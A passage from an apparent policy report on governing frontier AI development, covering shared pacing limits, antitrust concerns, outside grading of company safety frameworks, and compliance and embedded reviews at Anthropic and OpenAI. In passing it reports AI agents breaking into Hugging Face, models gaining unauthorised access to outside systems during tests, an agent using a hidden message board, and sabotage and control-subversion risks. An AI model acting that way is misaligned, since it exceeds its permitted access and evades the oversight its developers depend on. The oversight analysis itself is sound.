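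These cases suggest that a leading company can survive a delay of weeks. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from most customers and still grew quickly in the following months. But these cases are weak evidence about whether a company could survive a pause of a year or more, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. OpenAI also had a pressing reason to stop, since it had just lost control of its agents. A company worried about a more speculative danger might find it harder to convince its staff and investors to accept a delay.

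A board can make the argument more precise by comparing the delay with the company's lead. Repairing the failed biological filter would take six weeks. A company six months ahead would lose about a quarter of its lead, and one a year ahead about an eighth. The directors of a company with no lead would need to know how well the rival's model was protected. If the rival had a working filter, releasing a model without one would create a new danger.

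The claim that losing the lead would harm safety also needs evidence. Anthropic argues that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. A company that stopped training new models could still study the ones it had, but it would earn less money to fund that research and might have no access to the systems that most needed it. Managers could estimate for the board how much safety research their company loses with each month of delay, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such an estimate.

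### Proposals to slow down together

In the second version of the game, careful companies need some assurance that their rivals are careful too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way to build it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in the autumn of 2026. His plan has three steps:

- companies admit outside evaluators with access close to an employee's
- democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI development
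- the United States seeks cooperation on safety with China while keeping its export controls

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Advocating them is weaker than requiring them, and he calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of development, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

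On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. At each point in a test document, researchers record the probability the model gave to the word fragment that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, meaning that the models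 were as uncertain as if they were choosing among that many equally likely fragments.

Eight days later, Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew. The two wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and called this a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make", as quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because the limits can move, but if they loosened only when safeguards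 improved, they would still restrain a company whose safeguards did not.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He also explained why loss would make a poor limit by itself. Companies' figures are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own private code. Loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A company that reached a limit on pretraining could shift its effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path".

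In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Such a limit would give companies a reason to relabel that work as safety research or product development, so Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that counts some harmless work over one that misses work that speeds up AI development.

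Verification is the larger difficulty, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating gains little from a limit if each rival measures its own compliance in private. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either OpenAI essay, whereas Kaplan's reply includes evaluators embedded in the companies. Anthropic has proposed that such evaluators check how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures.

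### The problem of competition law

Rival companies cannot freely agree to slow down. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could look like one even if the motive was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

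Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements among competitors. In 1969 the US government accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement among AI companies could likewise protect their profits, keep out smaller developers, or hold back a safety improvement that one of them was ready to introduce.

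Companies have more freedom to act separately than jointly. Each can publish its own limit, react to what rivals publish, and ask the government for rules that bind everyone. This may be one reason Pachocki proposed that companies apply the measure individually. Anthropic's promises to match careful rivals also require no agreement. Legislation would be legally safer still, since companies that obey a law on the pace of development are not conspiring. Until such a law exists, a board considering joint restraint needs advice from a competition lawyer, but fear of breaking competition law does not excuse the board from deciding what its own company will do.

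### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitment Anthropic had dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

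The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so their number is weak evidence for any particular remedy. The statement does expose a difficulty in the race argument, though it doesn't show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. Anthropic says it must stay near the front because less careful companies would otherwise set the pace, but for its rivals, Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

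### Evidence for a race to the top

Amodei argues that a leading company can also push its rivals to behave better, which he calls a race to the top. He describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but the only evidence is Amodei's own account, which supports his strategy as Anthropic's chief executive, and companies that take an interest in a practice may not adopt it.

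The spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic's first policy is better evidence that one company's caution can influence its rivals. Anthropic reports that some companies have also introduced filters like its own against biological weapons. METR and several governments were encouraging such frameworks too, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, but it did show that such a policy was workable.

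Rivals have been much slower to copy anything that might stop a launch. Anthropic says its thresholds did not produce the agreement about risk it had hoped for, and Karnofsky saw nothing close to regulation that would require ambitious safeguards or a pause. A race to the top seems to work for practices that are visible and fairly cheap. Companies can also follow each other toward weaker commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's new policy as a reason to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

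Disclosure may be improving. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures twelve days after Pachocki published OpenAI's, and said he was responding in kind. Embedded evaluators will be a harder test, because they take up staff time and see company secrets. If rivals admit them on similar terms without being legally required to, Amodei will have much stronger evidence than his recruits' conversations.

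## How outside groups grade the published frameworks

Companies can compete over safety only if someone can tell a strong safety framework from a weak one. Several outside groups now try to do this, mostly by reading the published text. They can see what a company has promised and how precisely, but much less about whether the company keeps its promises.

### From a document to a grade

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, set out an early grading method for GovAI when only four companies had published frameworks. They proposed seven criteria, grouped under three questions:

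- Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? Reviewers judge how credible its reasoning is and how well it allows for mistakes.
- Will the company follow it? Reviewers judge whether the commitments are feasible, whether the company makes sure that staff comply, and whether the responsible staff have enough resources and independence.
- Can outsiders check? Reviewers judge how clearly the company explains its commitments and how much outside scrutiny it accepts.

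Reviewers apply the criteria using 21 narrower questions, called indicators. One is whether people with competing interests, such as the product team, can interfere with the staff who carry out the framework. In the case of the failed filter, a reviewer would check whether anyone eager to launch could overrule the safety officer. Reviewers then grade the framework on each criterion from A, the "gold standard", to F. A C means the framework covers the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses.

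Alaga and his co-authors suggested three ways to organise the grading. Independent experts could fill in a survey, or they could take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade separately, discuss their reasons and may then change their grades. The third option is for a company to let auditors see confidential documents and talk to staff. Only auditors could properly answer many of the questions about compliance, because a reader of the framework may learn that a safety officer exists, but not whether the officer has enough money or dares to object.

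Alaga and colleagues gave sample grades only to invented frameworks. They warned that many of their seven criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that they weighted them equally although some surely matter more.

### What the later graders read and how they weigh it

SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, has graded real frameworks in much finer detail. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% for not mentioning a subject, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for moderate coverage and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. At least two researchers checked each initial score, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

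SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, also took account of research papers and reports on individual models. Stelling and her co-authors read only the frameworks, so that large companies would not gain an advantage by publishing more. They gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and how it governs the whole process. The governance score has six parts:

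- decision-making, such as who owns each risk and who decides on a release (25%)
- advice and challenge, such as an executive risk officer (20%)
- internal and external audit (20%)
- oversight by a board committee or another body above management (20%)
- culture, including whether staff can speak up (10%)
- transparency (5%)

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in up to six domains, only one of which covers safety frameworks. The index has 37 indicators, and each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators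 within a domain. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades.

METR records which of nine common elements each of the same twelve frameworks contains, but does not score them. In December 2025, all twelve included safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a plan for updates. Only seven committed to measuring a model's full ability.

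| Company | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Stelling and colleagues: governance | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute: governance and accountability | Future of Life Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B− | B | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | – | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C− | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
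| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | – | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | – | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | F | F (0.65) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | – | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | – | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | – | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | D− | F | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− | D− (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F | F | F (0.47) |
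| Mistral | – | – | F | F | F (0.33) |

The scores SaferAI gives are very low partly because its researchers chose a demanding standard. They call it aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already promise. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion would score 54% overall, against a median of 18%, and 75% on governance, against a median of 20%.

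Companies could therefore improve most easily on governance. Banks have had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors for decades, whereas nobody yet knows how to set a precise limit on the risk from an AI model. But eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

### Google DeepMind's two governance grades

Google DeepMind ranked tenth of the twelve companies on governance in SaferAI's study but third of nine in the institute's index. A C− cannot be converted into a percentage, and the two groups compared it with different companies, but the difference in rank is large.

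SaferAI's researchers assessed who makes decisions and who can challenge them. Google DeepMind scored 50% for its release procedure but nothing for naming the owner of each risk, for an executive risk officer or for a board committee. In SaferAI's mid-2025 ratings, which appear in Future of Life Institute (2025), the company scored 16% for governance overall and 28% for the advice and challenge component. Google DeepMind then replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and by the end of the year its score for advice and challenge had fallen to 14%.

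The institute's governance domain barely covers these matters. One of its four indicators concerns the company's legal structure and purpose, and the other three concern whistleblowing. Google DeepMind got some credit there because it had disclosed arrangements for reporting concerns, though the reviewers also noted complaints of retaliation. SaferAI bases only about 3% of its governance score on whether staff can speak up, and it gave Google DeepMind zero for this because the company's framework did not cover the subject.

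Both grades can therefore be fair. An employee deciding whether to report a problem would learn more from the institute's evidence, while a director who wants to know who can stop a launch would learn more from SaferAI's. The two groups agree on that narrower point. The institute's reviewers read a newer version of the framework and still could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

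### How far the graders agree

The institute and SaferAI ranked the five companies they both graded in almost the same order. The institute graded Google DeepMind's safety framework above Meta's, while SaferAI put Meta ahead by one point. Their agreement is weak confirmation of the ranking, because the institute's experts used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard that also counts research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

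A score depends almost entirely on the standard used. Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, researchers compared companies' statements with a list of practices the UK government had proposed. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence reports that Google DeepMind scored 75%, although the company had not yet published a safety framework.

A grader's scores can also change when the framework does not. OpenAI did not change its framework between April and the end of 2025, yet SaferAI raised its score for OpenAI's release procedure from 50% to 75% and lowered its score for incident escalation from 50% to 25%. The two changes cancelled out, and OpenAI's total for decision-making stayed at 28%. SaferAI's totals are therefore probably more reliable than its scores on any single criterion. The researchers concede that scoring involves judgment, but they publish their reasoning, so readers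 can check it. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they differed.

Small changes in the institute's letter grades and rankings mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C when its score moved from 2.31 to 2.28, and one passage of the 2026 index still gives it a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below 1.10. The 2026 edition also had one new reviewer, two new indicators and one more company.

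### Whether a vague framework can score well

METR's method is the easiest to satisfy with general language, because it records only whether a framework addresses a subject. METR counts all twelve frameworks as having accountability measures, including NVIDIA's, which SaferAI gave zero for both audit and board oversight. METR's comparison is still useful for finding what a company has left out.

SaferAI tries to prevent this by scoring phrases such as "may consider" lower than firm promises, but it doesn't always succeed. xAI tied for the highest score, 50%, on the criterion about halting development when safeguards fail, although it had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. It also ranked second of the twelve for culture, with 58%, partly because it stated that it "seriously considers safety and security" and partly because it had more concrete protections for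 whistleblowers. In 2026 the institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

A clear commitment can also score well without being strong. Stelling and colleagues say they check whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. They gave OpenAI 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk. That committee can review decisions and require reports, but the framework sets no point at which managers must tell it about a particular model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also earned 90% as an advisory committee, although the institute's reviewers wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the group. SaferAI counted that weakness under a separate criterion, where OpenAI got 50%.

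### Whether candour costs a company points

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+. Two months later, in February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause and published long explanations of why. The next edition of the index gave its framework a B−.

One reviewer nevertheless wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade probably rose because the new policy gave more detail on threats and provided for outside reviews of Risk Reports, though the change in the panel may also have affected the average. Anthropic's candour didn't stop the grade from rising. The result is a little worrying, since a company can apparently give up its most demanding promise and still improve its grade by documenting everything else more thoroughly.

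Other companies gained less from being frank. Cohere explained that it had excluded nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it thought the research on them was too immature. It got 10% for justifying its exclusions. Google DeepMind admitted that its thresholds for misaligned models were exploratory and that it had therefore set no explicit rule for accepting those risks. SaferAI gave it 10% for defining its risk tolerance. These low scores are defensible, because disclosing a gap does not fill it. But a company that filled the gap with a confident promise it did not intend to keep would have scored higher.

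SaferAI's researchers recognise that, because they take each framework at face value, they may overrate companies that promise much and do little, and underrate careful companies that publish less. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, despite committing in its framework to share them. They respond that companies should make these commitments in public, even if that exposes them to legal liability, because accountability is one purpose of a framework.

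The institute also cannot easily tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little, and it has to assume that official reports are true. Its reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for being open about its models' misbehaviour, so disclosure can help. But when they found no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some saw little to evaluate while others noted the clean record. A company may therefore also benefit from keeping its problems secret.

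### Whether companies write for the graders

A company can earn some points by adding a paragraph to its framework. A board committee accounts for a tenth of SaferAI's governance score, and Google DeepMind got zero for it. If Google DeepMind described a committee as fully as OpenAI does, its governance score would rise from 12% to 21%, just above the median. Alphabet's directors can already overrule its managers, so the new paragraph might not change any launch decisions.

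G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall and second on governance, ahead of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so the high score may show how much familiarity with the standard helps. The researchers disclosed SaferAI's role, and G42 has some unusually firm commitments, such as a yearly outside audit of its compliance. But a grader should not mark work it helped to produce, so the result deserves less weight. Companies with less capable models can also make ambitious promises more easily, because they may never have to carry them out.

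The largest companies show little sign of writing their frameworks to please SaferAI. Google DeepMind and xAI revised theirs during its study, and both lost points for replacing specific commitments with vaguer ones. Some frameworks have become fuller, which SaferAI connects with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Those deadlines give companies a stronger motive than a grade does.

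Companies respond to the institute's survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five leading companies "a win for transparency". Five answered again in 2026, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

The industry's main objection is to the standard itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic is another argument against rigid commitments. SaferAI's researchers accept that flexibility may suit a document that helps a company learn, but they reply that regulators and investors need commitments they can check, and that today's frameworks mostly do not provide them.

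### Whether high grades predict fewer incidents

There is little evidence so far that companies with higher grades have fewer safety incidents. OpenAI came second in SaferAI's study, and the institute ranked it first for risk assessment in its 2026 index. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the month the index came out. Anthropic's and Meta's models also reportedly gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and both companies scored above the median in SaferAI's study.

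Good frameworks may still be useful. The companies with the highest grades also build some of the most capable models, test them hardest and disclose more of what goes wrong, so they would probably report more incidents even if they were safer. Companies with low grades have sometimes had serious incidents too. For example, people reportedly used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of children. But the institute counts such incidents in its overall grades, so using those grades to predict them would be circular. A dozen companies and a handful of known incidents are also too few for a statistical test to settle whether good frameworks help. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warned its business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

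Scores for a written promise have been a poor guide to whether it would last. SaferAI's study gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI the top score of 50% for their policies on halting development. Anthropic dropped its promise about two months later. OpenAI paused only part of its work when it thought Astra might be Critical. The institute's reviewers judged that Meta had also retreated.

The reviewers' written comments were more useful than the letter grades. The reviewers noticed that outside testers had finished their work on OpenAI's models only after a period of broad internal use, and they advised the company to assess the risks of internal deployment beforehand. OpenAI placed first for risk assessment, but a director who also read the comments would have had a good question to ask about unreleased models. By then, weeks had passed since OpenAI's staff first saw an agent using the hidden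 message board.

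## How reviewers with inside access check what companies do

People who grade published frameworks can't see a company's test records, its internal messages or the reasons for a particular decision. Reviewers with inside access can see at least some of these. They can carry out a compliance review, which checks whether the company did what its safety framework says. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk.

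A company can comply with its safety framework and still launch a dangerous model. Suppose the managers in the case of the failed biological filter had read the test result, recorded their reasons and launched anyway. If the framework was loose enough to allow this, they would have complied, but the launch could still have been dangerous. A company can also breach its framework when the model is safe, as might happen if managers forgot a required signature.

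### The steps of a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to make companies more likely to follow their frameworks, and to give directors and outsiders better grounds for trusting them. They also expect costs, security risks and some damage to companies' reputations. For the failed filter, a review might go like this:

1. The reviewer and the company agree on the exact claims to check. Nobody can test "we take biological risk seriously". A reviewer can test "we release no model over the threshold until its filter has withstood expert attack".
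2. The reviewer collects test logs, drafts, approvals, messages and board minutes, then interviews the biologists, the engineers and the safety officer separately. The interviews matter because the written file may not show that anyone objected.
3. The reviewer tests samples instead of relying on the company's summary. This could mean rerunning some of the attacks on the filter, or tracing several past releases from the first test to the final approval.
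4. For each claim, the reviewer concludes that the company complied, that it did not, or that the evidence is too thin to tell.
5. The company corrects factual errors and contests findings it disagrees with. Someone other than the managers under review, such as a board committee, settles what remains.
6. The reviewer publishes as much as security allows, and the company announces what it will change.

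Random sampling is good at detecting common failures but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a company made 300 safety decisions in a year and a reviewer checks 30 at random. If managers broke the rules in 30 decisions, the sample will almost certainly include at least one breach. If they broke the rules in only three, the reviewer has about a 73% chance of missing all of them, and one of those three could be the launch with the failed filter. A reviewer should therefore check every decision about the most dangerous models and sample only the routine ones.

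The timing of a review also matters, because a reviewer who arrives after the launch can report a breach but can't prevent it. According to Homewood and colleagues, a company has to decide in advance when reviews will take place and what a bad finding should mean for further development or release.

### Levels of assurance

A reviewer who spent a week reading documents and one who spent a year inside a company with access to everything can both report that it complied. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed a scale to distinguish such reviews. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most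 advanced.

The scale measures how much confidence a review can support, not how safe the company is. A thorough audit could conclude with great confidence that a company is doing badly. Directors can use the scale to request a specific level of review, since a board that asks only for "an independent review" may get the cheapest kind.

### Anthropic's two kinds of outside review

Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The check is limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the RSO approved a Risk Report and sent it to the board, but would not assess whether they were right to approve it. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish the result.

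External reviewers of Risk Reports judge whether a report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They also say where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They assess the redactions too, including whether any hides information relevant to a disagreement. At least one reviewer must see each section, and Anthropic removes only what it must for legal reasons.

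The LTBT must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers need to understand how tests of AI models can mislead, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Their organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors cannot have one either, and they cannot be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

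### What METR found in Anthropic's risk assessments

METR's first review, in October 2025, covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. METR (2025) got more evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation, and both organisations revised their documents several times. METR accepted the report's conclusion and found the redactions justified on balance. Such revision probably improves a report, but it also makes it harder for readers to see what the reviewer had to correct.

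METR was more critical in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly but that the reasoning was weak in several places. METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which is roughly how good it was at catching a misaligned model.

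Two months later METR published a review that agreed with Anthropic's February Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but rejected Anthropic's argument for this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

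METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of reports since the model's release that it had automated a whole field. A compliance review might have found nothing wrong, since Anthropic had written the report and reached a defensible conclusion. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. Readers can therefore see the errors, which was difficult under the October process.

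In November 2026, METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold, because they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Managers who sincerely but mistakenly judge that a model is below a threshold have still followed the procedure, so only a reviewer who examines the underlying evidence can challenge their judgment.

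These reviews are good evidence that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, but there is less evidence that its criticism changes decisions. METR published its comments on the February report in May and on the August report in November, when the models were already in use. The comments could improve Anthropic's next report, but they came too late to affect the decisions behind the one under review.

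### From reading reports to working inside

A reviewer of a Risk Report starts from an argument the company has written. In early 2026 METR tried a broader approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one on all four, after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. Because METR was assessing companies rather than single models, it did not have to wait for a model release.

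Embedded assessors have more access, close to an employee's. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that testers who see only the final version of a model miss dangers that arise while the company is using it internally, and can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers everything or how staff react to an alert. Apollo does this kind of work itself, so it benefits if companies accept the argument. But the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an unreleased prototype, supports the argument.

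Anthropic committed to embedded assessors in September 2026 and soon named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

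Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can, however, require METR to remove sensitive details, and it did so for most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of the company's research. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment on the evidence that experts could most easily disagree about.

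### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced a pilot with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI could detect it.
- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to.
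- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

These projects mostly check models and OpenAI's tests of them. None is mainly a review of compliance with the *Preparedness Framework*, so none is designed to find out whether OpenAI's leaders followed the framework's rules on a particular release. OpenAI has shown some interest in such questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough, and to ask whether staff kept to the conditions in them.

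Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms of access. Starting in early December, its staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many records of past training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

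Conversations with staff are the most contentious part of this access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet.

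Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a failed test, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings. But an employee who knew that managers would hear about the conversation might say nothing, particularly after OpenAI's recent dismissals of safety staff.

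The pilot still improves on what OpenAI offered before. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract classed the terms of the agreement as confidential. A tester who had accepted that contract could not have described its restrictions without permission, whereas Apollo and Transluce have described theirs publicly.

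### The two arrangements compared

The companies' terms differ between reviewers, so the table names the reviewer where a term applies to only one.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has inside access? | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| How much can they see? | METR has employee-like access | Selected models, tests and records, depending on the project |
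| Who pays? | Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing and equipment |
| How does the company handle conflicts of interest? | Reviewers of Risk Reports can have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff | OpenAI screens Transluce's staff; its protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| Who hears disputes? | Reviewers of Risk Reports may publish complaints about Anthropic's conduct | For Transluce, OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the SSC; it can also go directly to the SSC |
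| What can the company keep out of print? | Confidential details, though METR can disclose that Anthropic removed them | Confidential details, and for Transluce all results on internal-only models |
| Which directors or trustees are involved? | The LTBT approves reviewers of Risk Reports and can request a private review | The SSC receives Transluce's findings without redactions |

METR appears to have broader access at Anthropic than Transluce has at OpenAI, but OpenAI has given Transluce a better way to reach directors. The SSC will read findings that the public cannot, including any on internal-only models, and executives cannot soften them first. But the committee's part-time members will need someone to read technical reports closely enough for them to act.

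The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of OpenAI's terms. If Transluce had found, in a research prototype, the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, it could have told the SSC but not Hugging Face or the public.

### Why companies limit what reviewers see and publish

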